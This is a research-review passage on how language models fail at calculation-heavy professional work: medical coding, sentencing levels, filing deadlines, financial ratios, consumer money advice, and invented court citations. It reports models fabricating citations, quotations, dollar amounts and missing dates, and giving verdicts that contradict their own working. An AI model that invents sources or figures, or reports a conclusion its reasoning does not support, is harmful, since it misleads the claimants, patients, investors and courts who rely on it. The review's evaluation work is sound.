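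In the medical task, the model reads a discharge summary, which describes a patient's hospital stay, and lists the ICD-10-CM codes for the patient's diagnoses. US hospitals use these codes for billing and statistics. The coding manual has a 1,304-page alphabetical index, a 1,942-page list that defines 34,502 codes, and 120 pages of guidelines. For each diagnosis, a coder searches the index, checks the suggested code in the list, and consults the guidelines to see whether that code excludes or requires others.

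The 1,000 test cases come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The reference answers are the codes that hospital coders assigned, an average of 12.85 per patient. Soni and colleagues left out admissions with codes that had changed between 2017 and 2019 so that every answer would fit the 2019 manual.

In the legal task, the model reads a list of facts about a federal crime and works out the total offence level. Judges combine this number with the defendant's criminal history to find the recommended range of prison terms. The model has to identify the statute, find the guideline that covers it, add or subtract levels for the circumstances, and combine the results if there are several offences.

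Soni and colleagues took the reference levels from sentencing memoranda, in which a party argues for a particular sentence, and used the government's memorandum where they could. They started with 833 court files. A language model discarded those with too little information to support the proposed level, leaving 250. Human reviewers approved 200 of these.

GPT-5 had access to the manuals in all four methods:

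- In *single-pass retrieval*, a search program selects passages once and GPT-5 answers from them.
- In *repeated retrieval*, GPT-5 can search again before it answers.
- In *tool use*, GPT-5 browses the manuals step by step, for example by opening one section or looking up one code.
- In the *staged* method, a series of separate GPT-5 workers handle one part of the task each and pass on short reports. They have the same browsing tools.

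### Working out an offence level

One of the cases concerns a defendant who obtained credit cards with stolen and invented identities and spent the proceeds on a marijuana business. There were three offences: conspiracy to commit bank fraud, aggravated identity theft, and conspiracy to make or distribute marijuana. The fraud starts at level 7, with increases for the loss, the number of victims, sophisticated methods and the defendant's role:

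7 + 16 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 30

(A summary table in the same paper gives the starting level as 20, but that would make the total 43, so it must be a mistake.) The marijuana offence starts at 24, with increases for keeping premises for drugs and for the defendant's role:

24 + 2 + 3 = 29

The identity theft carries its own mandatory sentence and stays out of the sum.

To combine the two levels, a court counts *units*. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2011 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual*, the most serious group of offences counts as one unit, and so does any other group that is equally serious or up to four levels lower. The Commission's *Multiple Counts Decision Tree* adds that a group five to eight levels lower counts as half a unit, and one nine or more levels lower doesn't count. The groups at levels 30 and 29 therefore count as one unit each, and two units add two levels to the higher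 level, making it 32. The defendant accepted responsibility, which lowers the level by three, to 29.

The arithmetic is easy, but working out which increases apply, and at what point, is difficult. A model that added the two levels for drug premises to the combined level, instead of to the marijuana offence, would get 31. A model that left out the three levels for the defendant's role in the marijuana offence would still get 29, because that offence would be at level 26, which is still within four levels of 30. A grader who checked only the final answer would miss the second mistake.

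The rule will also change on 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervenes, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Multiple Counts Amendment* (2026). Under the Commission's *2026 Amendment Multiple Counts* (2026), courts will no longer count units and will use the highest level of any offence or group. In this example that gives 30, or 27 after the reduction. For someone with little or no criminal record, level 29 means 87 to 108 months in prison and level 27 means 70 to 87. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) is also adjusting its monetary tables for inflation on the same date, which could reduce the 16 levels for the loss.

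A model that recalls the old rule after that date will make the same kind of mistake as one that uses an old kidney equation or the wrong year's poverty level. The U.S. Sentencing Commission made the change partly because people found the old rules confusing and sometimes misapplied them. It estimates that the sentence would stay the same in 93% of the cases to which the rules applied. Soni and colleagues' test cases use the 2021 to 2025 manuals, so the amendment does not affect their scores.

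### Exact and partial scores

In the table, precision is the share of GPT-5's codes that match the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference codes that GPT-5 found.

| Method | Codes: exact set | Codes: precision | Codes: recall | Main diagnosis right | Offence level: exact | Offence level: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass retrieval | 1% | 52% | 33% | 42.7% | 7.5% | 2.87 levels |
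| Repeated retrieval | 1% | 59% | 37% | 45.7% | 11% | 2.80 levels |
| Tool use | 1% | 58.9% | 26.8% | 20% | 15.5% | 3.04 levels |
| Staged | 0.7% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 50.1% | 14.5% | 2.34 levels |

The two exact scores are not comparable, because one offence level is much easier to match than a set of 13 codes. A coder with an 86.5% chance of getting each code right, independently of the others, would get the whole set right only about 15.5% of the time. GPT-5 was far less accurate than that on individual codes. With repeated retrieval, it listed about eight codes per patient, of which nearly five were right, and missed another eight that it should have listed.

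Some of the omissions may be due to the prompt, which for both retrieval methods told GPT-5 to prefer "conservative omission over guessing" and to leave out unclear codes. This is a sensible way to avoid invented diagnoses, but it makes an exact match with a long list of codes very unlikely.

Offence levels were usually closer to the reference, but an average error of two or three levels can still matter. Three levels can add tens of months to the recommended range, and well over five years in the most serious cases.

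The staged method's sentencing scores are uncertain because 35 of its 200 runs ended without an answer, after the text of a statute triggered the provider's content filter. Its score of 14.5% could mean 29 correct answers in all 200 runs or 24 in the 165 that finished. If it was 29, the staged method was right in 17.6% of the runs it finished, which would make it slightly better than tool use. Its average error could also be low partly because of which cases dropped out.

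### Fifty failed runs

Soni and colleagues examined 50 failed runs of the tool-use method, 25 from each task, and labelled each by the first visible mistake.

| First visible mistake | Diagnosis codes | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Global inconsistency | 22 | 16 |
| Stopped too early | 3 | 4 |
| Left out a required element | 0 | 5 |

"Global inconsistency" usually means that GPT-5 made a wrong choice early and then reasoned consistently from it. In diagnosis coding, it chose the wrong index term or family of codes, and its later steps made sense only within that family. In sentencing, it started from the wrong guideline. The label also covers sentencing runs where GPT-5 combined offences without checking the calculation as a whole. The mistakes that appeared only in sentencing, such as missing a mandatory reduction after choosing a plausible guideline, came later in the calculation.

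Of the 50 failures, 38 fall into one category, and the model and methods were the same in both professions, but the category is too broad to be strong evidence for a shared cause. GPT-5 could have chosen the wrong index term because it misread the discharge summary, searched badly or misunderstood the manual, and Soni and colleagues did not try to separate retrieval from reasoning.

The sample is also small. If the two tasks were equally prone to leaving out required elements, all five such failures would fall in sentencing about one time in 40. A gap as large as 22 against 16 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Labelling each failed run by its first mistake hides later ones, so a diagnosis-coding run that began in the wrong family could also have left out required codes.

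### Long procedures as a cause

Soni and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of staying consistent through a long procedure. They describe a run as a series of states:

sₜ₊₁ = τ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is everything the system has at step *t*: the case, the rules and decisions so far, and the partial answer. The action aₜ might be opening a section or revising a code, and τ is how the manual determines what follows. To solve a case, the system must reach the right answer by steps the manual allows. One bad early step can rule out the right answer, even if every later step looks reasonable.

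The coding results fit the candidate cause called loss of consistency, which predicts that models will also fail at long procedures without numbers. But a model that follows a wrong branch coherently has selected the wrong rule rather than lost consistency, and it might have done the same in a procedure with only two steps. A good way to tell these failures apart would be to check whether accuracy falls as the number of codes or offences rises, but Soni and colleagues don't report this.

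The staged method partly tests whether the main problem is keeping track of a long task. Each worker handles only a short part, so exact scores should improve if it is. The scores hardly changed, although the main diagnosis was right much more often than with tool use. This is weak evidence against length as the main cause, since the workers may have lost information when they passed on their reports.

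Compared with single-pass retrieval, tool use doubled the exact score in sentencing, but in diagnosis coding it lowered recall and more than halved the share of correct main diagnoses. A remedy for a shared cause should help in both tasks. However, the tasks used different browsing tools and prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

If giving GPT-5 the right guideline or index term to start from sharply reduced failures in both tasks, a wrong first step would be a plausible shared cause. Nobody ran that experiment, so the 38 failures show only that GPT-5's mistakes in the two professions fit the same description.

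Errors in the reference answers make it even harder to tell what went wrong. A sentencing memorandum records the level one party wanted, and the court may have found a different one. Deciding whether a defendant's methods were "sophisticated" partly requires judgment, so two careful lawyers could reach different totals from the same facts. Hospital coders also disagree with each other, and they normally work from the full record, while GPT-5 saw only the discharge summary.

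One of the worked examples seems to contain a coding error. The discharge summary attributes the patient's constipation to opioids, but the reference answer is K59.00, the ICD-10-CM code for unspecified constipation, instead of K59.03, the code for drug-induced constipation. A model that chose K59.03 would fail the case.

These results also don't measure how often GPT-5 invents codes or rules, because none of the failure categories covers fabrication. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models may do considerably better with the same manuals.

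### Filing deadlines

Legal deadlines also involve easy arithmetic. In the UK cases discussed here, an employee had three months to bring a claim of unfair dismissal, "beginning with" the date the job ended. That date counts as the first day, so someone whose job ended on 10 March had until 9 June. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains that in Germany a period triggered by an event starts the day after it. Three months would end on 10 June, or on the next working day if 10 June is a weekend or holiday.

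Under the UK rule, the employee also contacts Acas, a public conciliation service, before making a claim, and the time limit pauses until Acas issues a certificate. If the employee in the example contacted Acas on 1 May and received the certificate on 31 May, the 30-day pause would move the deadline to 9 July. The employee must also have at least a month after the certificate to claim, which 9 July already allows.

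Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, tested models on six judgments of the UK Employment Appeal Tribunal, which gave seven rulings because one judgment involved two statutes. They removed every sentence that revealed the deadline or the outcome, supplied the statute and the conciliation rule, and asked the models to calculate the deadline, show their working and decide whether the claim was in time.

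| Model | Verdict right | Exact deadline | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 87.2 days |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 77.3 days |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 99.0 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 50.5 days |

GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-5.4 nano at finding the date but no better at the verdict. It counted the first day correctly in all seven cases, but in two of them its verdict was that the claim was in time even though its working showed the claim was late. The three GPT models made this error in six of their 21 answers and never made the opposite one. This reporting failure is dangerous because a claimant who trusts the verdict may miss the deadline. The answer format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the models may have chosen a verdict before calculating anything.

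A model can also be right that a claim is late but wrong about the deadline. If a claim is 61 days late, a model that calculates the deadline one day too early will still call it late. One model made two errors that cancelled out, giving the correct deadline before accounting for any pause for conciliation.

Some of the smaller models invented dates for missing Acas certificates. They made up an input, like writing down a weight that is not in the patient's chart. Zhyrko and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

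They also tried a version of the remedy that worked for tax, in which a language model extracts the dated facts and a conventional program computes the deadline. Given facts that people had checked, the program reproduced six of the seven rulings. The seventh judgment left out the conciliation dates the program needed.

For a larger test, Zhyrko and colleagues moved the starting date in each case to create 427 variations, half in time and half late. Using facts extracted by Gemma, the program was right on 90.2% of the variations it answered, while Gemma alone was right on 61.2% of those. But the program gave no answer for a third of the variations, so over all 427 it scored 60.4%, slightly less than Gemma's 64.6%.

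Almost all of the difficulty was in choosing the event the deadline is counted from. The program's verdict was right 98.3% of the time when Gemma extracted the right starting date, but only 53.8% of the time when it extracted a wrong one, which is little better than chance. The program also produced the reference answers, so this experiment can't reveal mistakes in how the program represents the law. The 427 variations come from only seven rulings, which is too few to estimate how often such errors occur in general.

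Sometimes the starting date is a legal question. In a case about continuing conduct, all four models chose an end date 206 days away from the tribunal's. The appeal court described the tribunal's choice as "clearly open to it", so the models' choice may also have been defensible. A program can show a lawyer the result of each possible date, but it cannot determine which date is right.

A separate test gave Gemma invented cases with all the facts supplied. When the first date in a chain changed, Gemma corrected the whole chain in 93% to 97% of cases with two links and 90% to 97% of cases with three. It did much worse on single deadlines, getting 67% right when the period was in digits and 47% when it was an expression such as "a fortnight". For this model, the wording of the period mattered more than the length of the chain. Three links is very short compared with a sentencing calculation,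 so the test doesn't rule out a loss of consistency in longer chains.

### Compensation sums

Arithmetic errors do matter in some legal work. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested models on calculating the compensation that Chinese courts award for job termination, workplace injuries and traffic accidents. In one case, an injured worker was due three months' pay at 7,076 yuan a month, which is 21,228 yuan. HanFei, a model trained on legal texts, gave 24,792. It then added this to another benefit of 35,280 and got 48,984 instead of 60,072. A calculator would have prevented both errors.

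GPT-4o generated the questions and answers from court documents, and reviewers with legal training checked part of the output. The questions contain the facts of the case, so the models had little to extract. Answering still required knowledge of the rules, such as the limit on what compulsory insurance pays.

All seven models built for legal work scored below 15%. The general model DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.42%. It did best on work injuries (81.96%) and worst on traffic accidents (63.64%), where a court may have to divide liability and apply several kinds of insurance. These results suggest that training on legal text doesn't teach a model to calculate, although much of the gap is probably because the legal models were small and mostly dated from 2023. The scores are a poor guide to how models from 2026 would perform.

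Zhang and colleagues also trained a very small model on these problems. Rewarding it for correct, properly formatted answers raised its score from 18.78% to 50.75%. Training it on easier problems first and adding a reward for mentioning legal elements, such as liability and insurance, raised the score to 60.65%. The extra reward only checks for keywords, so the model could earn it with faulty legal reasoning. Such training can improve every step at once, so the gain doesn't show which fault had limited the model's score.

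### Deadlines in practice

None of these studies traces a missed deadline or a wrong award to a language model. Missed deadlines were a common problem before chatbots. They accounted for 28% of malpractice claims, according to a 2019 publication for lawyers in Oregon that Heydari and Leowald cite. In the UK's immigration tribunal, the share of cases that ended because they were invalid or out of time rose from 3% in 2023/24 to 9% in early 2026, according to official figures that Zhyrko and colleagues quote. Chatbots became more common over the same period, but the figures don't show what caused the rise.

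Zhyrko and colleagues had a legal professional review their tool on three Dutch and EU immigration documents. All 18 dated facts the tool extracted were correct, but it missed six relevant dates and warned about only two of them. It also counted one deadline from the date of a decision, although the statute counts it from the date the person was notified. If the notice had arrived a week after the decision, the tool's deadline would have been a week too early.

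## Figures in financial analysis

A model has to find the right figures to answer a financial question, just as it has to find the event that a filing deadline is counted from. A company's annual report contains hundreds of figures, many with similar names. Calculating a financial ratio often takes a single division, but first the model has to find the right lines, read the column for the right year, notice whether the amounts are in thousands or millions, treat a figure in parentheses as negative, and choose the definition that the question calls for.

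### One ratio from Nvidia's accounts

Return on equity compares a company's profit with the value of its shareholders' stake. A common definition is

net income ÷ average of shareholders' equity at the start and end of the year

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2025 lists, in millions of dollars, net income of 72,880 and equity of 42,978 at the start of the year and 79,327 at the end. Average equity is therefore 61,152.5. The table shows the correct ratio, followed by what a model would get if it made only one mistake.

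| Mistake | Calculation | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72,880 ÷ 61,152.5 | 119.2% |
| Equity at the end of the year instead of the average | 72,880 ÷ 79,327 | 91.9% |
| All figures from fiscal year 2024 | 29,760 ÷ 32,539.5 | 91.5% |
| Only the profit from fiscal year 2024 | 29,760 ÷ 61,152.5 | 48.7% |
| Profit read as thousands | 72.88 ÷ 61,152.5 | 0.12% |

The correct answer probably looks the least plausible, because few companies earn more in a year than their shareholders' entire stake. A return of 48.7% would be plausible for a very profitable company, and 0.12% for one that barely broke even. The second and third rows differ by less than half a percentage point, although one comes from a different definition and the other from the wrong year, so someone who saw only "about 92%" could not tell which mistake the model had made.

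A model can easily take a figure from the wrong year. Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it covers most of calendar year 2024, but a model asked about "2024" may read the column for fiscal year 2024. Models can also make mistakes with units. These cancel out in a ratio if they affect both numbers equally, but the ratio will be wrong if the model converts only one number or takes the two from documents that use different units.

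All of these are miscalculations. Every input comes from Nvidia's accounts, and a calculator would return the same wrong answers.

### Agents that find their own figures

A *finance agent* is a model that searches for documents and uses tools over many steps. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 3,350 questions about 234 financial indicators. Fundamental indicators, such as return on equity, come from company accounts. Technical indicators, such as moving averages, come from share prices, and macroeconomic indicators describe whole economies. Most models gave the right formula more than 70% of the time, but the best system got only about 40% of final answers right.

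Yang and colleagues then took 100 failed runs from each of three agents and recorded the first error in each.

| First error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong data | 50.1% |
| A necessary figure missing | 19.8% |
| Wrong period | 10.2% |
| Formula wholly or partly wrong | 8.6% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
| Arithmetic | 2.7% |
| Answer to a different question | 1.0% |

Mistakes over periods and units together were more than six times as common as arithmetic errors. If an agent fails 60% of the time and its failures follow this pattern, perfect arithmetic would raise its accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, because the other failed runs contained other errors. However, all three agents could run Python, which may have prevented many arithmetic errors, so the table shows only how models fail when they already have a calculator. In some of the formula errors, the agent used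 a year-end balance where the indicator requires an average, as in the second row of the Nvidia table.

This breakdown does not show how often the agents invented a figure. Yang and colleagues compared each figure with a reference table, so a real number from the wrong row and a made-up number would both count as wrong data. The common mistakes they describe, choosing the wrong table entry and mixing reporting periods, both involve real figures.

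Other benchmarks group errors differently. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which uses companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has separate categories for wrong units and wrong periods but combines wrong formulas and bad arithmetic into one. *FinAuditing* (2025) separates extraction errors from calculation errors but gives each answer only one label, which hides any second error. On the easier problems in *FinanceReasoning*, errors in unit conversions, percentage formats, significant digits and signs mattered more than errors in formulas.

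### When the data is supplied

When Yang and colleagues also gave the three agents the formula and the raw data, accuracy on fundamental and macroeconomic indicators generally exceeded 80% and often came close to 100%. The gain was especially large for macroeconomic indicators, previously the hardest group, on which most models had got fewer than 30% of final answers right. These calculations are fairly simple, but the agents had struggled to find figures with the right geographic coverage, reporting frequency and seasonal adjustment.

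Technical indicators remained difficult, especially when questions required further steps, such as comparing or filtering results. For example, a moving average over 20 trading days requires the right 20 prices, and a question may need many such averages. Even within finance, the same remedy removed most failures for one kind of indicator but left many for another. Yang and colleagues supplied the formula and the data together, so their experiment does not separate the effects of the two. But the agents usually knew the formulas already, so most of the improvement probably came from the data.

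With clinical calculators, supplying the rule made the biggest difference. The contrast with finance is partly due to test design. MedCalc-Bench gives the model the patient's note, while the financial agents had to search the web for company accounts and economic statistics. If a clinical model had to search a hospital's files for last week's creatinine, finding the inputs might become the main problem there too.

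The benefit of code execution is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues compared models that made a single web search with agents that could search repeatedly and run Python, so two things changed at once. The agents were generally better at both finding data and calculating. Python does little to help find a company's accounts, so repeated searching probably explains a good part of the gain. The gain also varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash was the best model with a single search, but it improved much less as an agent than Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

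Models given the relevant financial knowledge can still make mistakes in later steps. In *XFinBench* (2025), after models received this knowledge, most of their remaining wrong answers to calculation questions had little to do with it, such as those caused by rounding errors. Sometimes a model followed the added knowledge so closely that it missed a simpler solution.

Older models also made many errors when they had access to documents. In 2023, the company Patronus AI tested models on 150 questions about SEC filings, using a benchmark called FinanceBench. Meta's Llama 2 could retrieve passages from a database of the documents, but according to Fortune (2023), it answered only 19% of the questions correctly, got 70% wrong and left 11% unanswered.

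### Invented amounts after financial training

Companies often adapt a general model to finance by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether this makes the numbers in the model's summaries more reliable. They made two main fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained the *writing* version on about 1,000 financial writing tasks, such as summaries and lists of risks. They trained the *mixed* version on the same tasks plus about 500 questions on financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

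All three models summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in those summaries had to come from somewhere else. Li and Liu sorted unsupported content into three levels by how hard it is to detect:

- *Overt*: an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion".
- *Covert-explicit*: a quantity without a currency, such as "3.3 billion".
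- *Covert-implicit*: a claim that implies a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Unsupported percentages also belong here.

The table gives the percentage of summaries that their automatic detector flagged at each level.

| Model | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| Writing version | 82.5 | 34.6 | 3.8 |
| Mixed version | 90.8 | 45.8 | 13.3 |

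(Li and Liu's abstract gives 98% for the mixed version's overt rate, but their count of 218 summaries out of 240 confirms 90.8%.)

The original model did even better than its row suggests, because most of its flagged summaries were false alarms in which it had correctly copied an amount or repeated a phrase such as "remained stable" from the source. On the 120 texts without amounts, the detector flagged only one of the original model's summaries as overt. The covert-explicit rates are too low. In a sample that two people checked, the detector missed 34 of the 73 covert-explicit cases that both people agreed on. It missed only one of 88 overt cases, so the very high overt rates for the fine-tuned models are much more trustworthy.

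One of the real texts, from Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2025, gives a 142% rise in data centre revenue but no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The writing version gave company revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million. The mixed version gave the same company revenue and a 14% rise in data centre revenue to $1.1 billion. Nvidia's actual revenue that year was $130.5 billion.

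The models repeated the same invented amounts in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the mixed version's summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the writing version's. Li and Liu call this "template injection". The models most likely learned these amounts, or at least the habit of including such amounts, from the synthetic training examples, but Li and Liu did not trace the source.

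Fine-tuning helped with some tasks. On a five-point automatic score, the writing version scored 4.9 at extracting key points, up from the original model's 3.8, but only 1.6 at summarising, down from 4.7. Li and Liu also trained a version only on calculation exercises. It came within 1% of the correct answer on 16 of 50 financial calculations, while the original model did so on none. The original model still invented almost no amounts in its summaries, so weak arithmetic cannot explain the fabrications, at least in this small model.

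Li and Liu also conclude that training on calculations makes fabrication worse. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the mixed version was also trained on the questions about financial concepts. On texts without amounts, its overt rate was lower than the writing version's (90.0% against 96.7%). The overall increase came from texts with amounts, where the rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7%. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the increase, because another version, trained on 3,500 writing tasks, had an overt rate of 64.6%. However, that figure makes this version look better than it was, because it often got stuck repeating one sentence.

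Li and Liu trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, on a single graphics card. The rates they report are therefore a poor guide to the best commercial models, but they are a good reason to test a fine-tuned model on texts that contain no amounts before using it.

### Two meanings of a wrong number

Li and Liu count any value or claim that cannot be traced to the input as a hallucination, which is somewhat broader than fabrication as defined here. If a text gives revenue of $100 million one year and $120 million the next, a strict check would flag a summary that says revenue rose by $20 million, because that amount is correct but does not appear in the text. The check would also flag a correct figure for Nvidia's data centre revenue that a model recalled from its training rather than the input.

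The definition also misses many serious mistakes. If a summary gives a company's profit as its revenue, the number still appears in the source, so a check that only looks for the number will accept it. Yang and colleagues describe real numbers taken from the wrong row or year as common. The two studies therefore measure largely different faults, and the 90.8% in one is not comparable with the 87.7% in the other (the total for data errors, including periods and units).

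An example from *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step financial reasoning, falls between the two. The model Finance-Qwen wrote "Assume 500M shares" and then calculated a company's market value as earnings per share times the price–earnings ratio. *FinChain* labels this a hallucination because nothing in the question supports the 500 million. But the output presented the figure as an assumption, not as a fact about the company. The formula is a separate mistake, since it gives the price of one share rather than the value of the company.

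In another example, GPT-5-mini rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 before multiplying by $2.03, so the rebate came out about a dollar too low. The stronger models in *FinChain* failed mainly on arithmetic and formulas, while the weaker ones also produced many more unsupported steps. If this holds more widely, unsupported steps will decline first as models improve, and miscalculations will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

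### Advice to savers and investors

Lloyds Bank estimates that more than 28 million British adults used chatbots for financial guidance in a year, according to Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance*.

In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reported that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. The finding comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), which reports an average error rate of 57% across 18 models and 121 questions. Saturn, a British company that sells software to financial advisers, commissioned the research and has a commercial interest in the result because its customers compete with free chatbots.

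The marking was also very strict. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, the test was run by an experienced paraplanner, someone who prepares the research and reports behind an adviser's recommendations. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. One free model recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first, but did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can have worse consequences. This omission is dangerous, but it involves no invented figure or bad arithmetic.

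Models failed 46% of the simple questions and 88% of the harder ones with several steps. Harder questions probably require more figures and warnings, so strict marking alone could produce much of this gap. Some models had a 99% error rate on the harder questions. The headline of CNews' *ИИ врет вам всегда* (2026), a Russian report based on the Financial Times' coverage, wrongly applies that figure to chatbots in general. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, got 39% of all questions wrong.

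Saturn's examples include calculation errors, overlooked tax changes and invented rules. Claude invented a rule when it told one user that a graduate could stop repaying a British student loan after moving abroad. The question required no calculation. In another answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension rule wrong, which could have cost a saver £17,500 in tax charges. The 57% figure counts all these kinds of error as well as omissions, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots invent things.

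In September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on money, consumer rights and other subjects and found "inaccurate, unclear and risky advice", according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. The organisation does not sell software to advisers, but it does sell its own money guidance.

Out-of-date information is another problem. Raconteur describes a test by the comparison site PsyFi Money in which every chatbot gave some wrong share or cryptocurrency prices, partly because they lacked live data. A wrong price may be a real one from an earlier date or a fabricated one at which nobody ever traded, and someone would have to check the price history to tell which.

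Consumer chatbots have also made simple arithmetic errors. Vice reports that Grok 3 Beta, a model from 2025, added $3,700 and $200 and got $4,900. But better arithmetic does not necessarily make a chatbot's financial advice safer. Gies Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) reports that researchers repeated an earlier test of ChatGPT-3.5 with version 4.0 and found, in the words of its headline, "better math, same financial risks".

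Professional-looking stock analysis can go wrong before any calculation begins. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) gives an example in which a model that was supposed to analyse Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel technology company, used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG, a German recruitment firm. A reader could catch this mistake by checking the company name on the accounts, but not by checking the arithmetic.

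## Court citations that do not exist

Language models sometimes cite decisions that no court made, or quote sentences that no judge wrote. Inexact arithmetic can't explain these errors, because citing a decision involves no calculation. The citation 543 B.R. 78, for example, refers to page 78 of volume 543 of the *Bankruptcy Reporter*, and a lawyer only has to copy it correctly. Citations are therefore a good test of whether models fabricate when a task demands an exact detail but no calculation.

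### A bankruptcy motion in New York

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Another firm in the case, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out errors in it. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised to the judge in a letter and blamed some of the errors on AI "hallucinations". The firm used that word for invented or misquoted legal sources, which is close to this report's definition of fabrication.

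The letter lists corrections to 42 passages, half of them in the motion. Many correct citations to real decisions. The motion placed *Soundview Elite* in volume 503 and dated it 2014, but the decision is in volume 543 and dates from 2016. Three page references to another decision were three to five pages too low.

False quotations are more serious. The motion quoted a decision about a company called Team Systems as saying that the defendants had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version quotes the court as finding "cause for concern" that the other side "may move or conceal assets". The error made the precedent look stronger than it was by turning a concern about what might happen into a finding that it had happened. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, which relays a New York Times report, also mentions passages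 attributed to real cases that seem to have been invented.

The other 21 passages are in five related filings, and the firm does not believe that AI caused any of those errors. One witness statement cited the wrong legal provision as the source of a 14-day delay, which is an error of rule selection. It also misstated part of the title of an Amnesty International report. A language model could easily make the same mistake, so an error alone doesn't show whether a person or a model made it. We can't tell from the letter which AI tool was used, or which errors in the motion came from the tool and which were manual. The case is good evidence that a prestigious firm can miss invented quotations, but we can't use it to calculate an error rate.

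The firm had rules that should have prevented these errors, and it trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". A separate review of citations also missed the errors. A program that checked only whether each cited decision exists would not have caught the Team Systems quotation, because the decision is real.

### Counting the cases

*AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions from around the world that deal with such material. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains the list. The table shows how it has grown.

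| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and the third from Charlotin's page. The vendor Vaquill took the last count from that page and adds that 1,492 of the decisions are from the United States. The list has grown steadily since December 2025, at nearly twice its earlier rate.

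Charlotin normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. He makes some exceptions, by his own judgment, where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Readers also send him cases. The list therefore leaves out every invention that nobody noticed, and every one that the parties corrected without a decision from the court. (Charlotin has also built a citation checker based on the database, so he has some commercial interest in the problem.)

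We can't calculate a failure rate from the count, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. The count could rise even while models improve, because more people use them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks also notes that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves, who may have no lawyer to check their filings.

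*Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023, is one of the earliest decisions about invented citations. Lawyers for a client suing an airline had cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned these, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

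More recently, invented material has appeared in judges' own orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose temporary order cited an appeal decision that did not exist. The order also included made-up extracts from legislation and statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026, the appeal court sent the case to a different judge.

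Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings. In 53% the cited case did not exist, in 20% the quotation was false, and in 26% the case was real but the filing misrepresented it. The last group may include misreadings as well as inventions, so clear fabrications probably make up closer to three quarters of the errors than all of them.

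### The Stanford tests

A controlled test can measure how often a model invents legal facts, which court records can't. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test, described in *Large Legal Fictions*. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of US federal court (the Supreme Court, the appeal courts and the district courts, where most cases start) and asked four models 14 kinds of question about them. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what legal principle it established.

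For nine kinds of question, the researchers compared the answer with existing data about the case. They had no reference answers for the other five kinds, such as questions about the facts behind a case, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be true, but a model can repeat the same false answer, so this method gives only a minimum rate of false answers.

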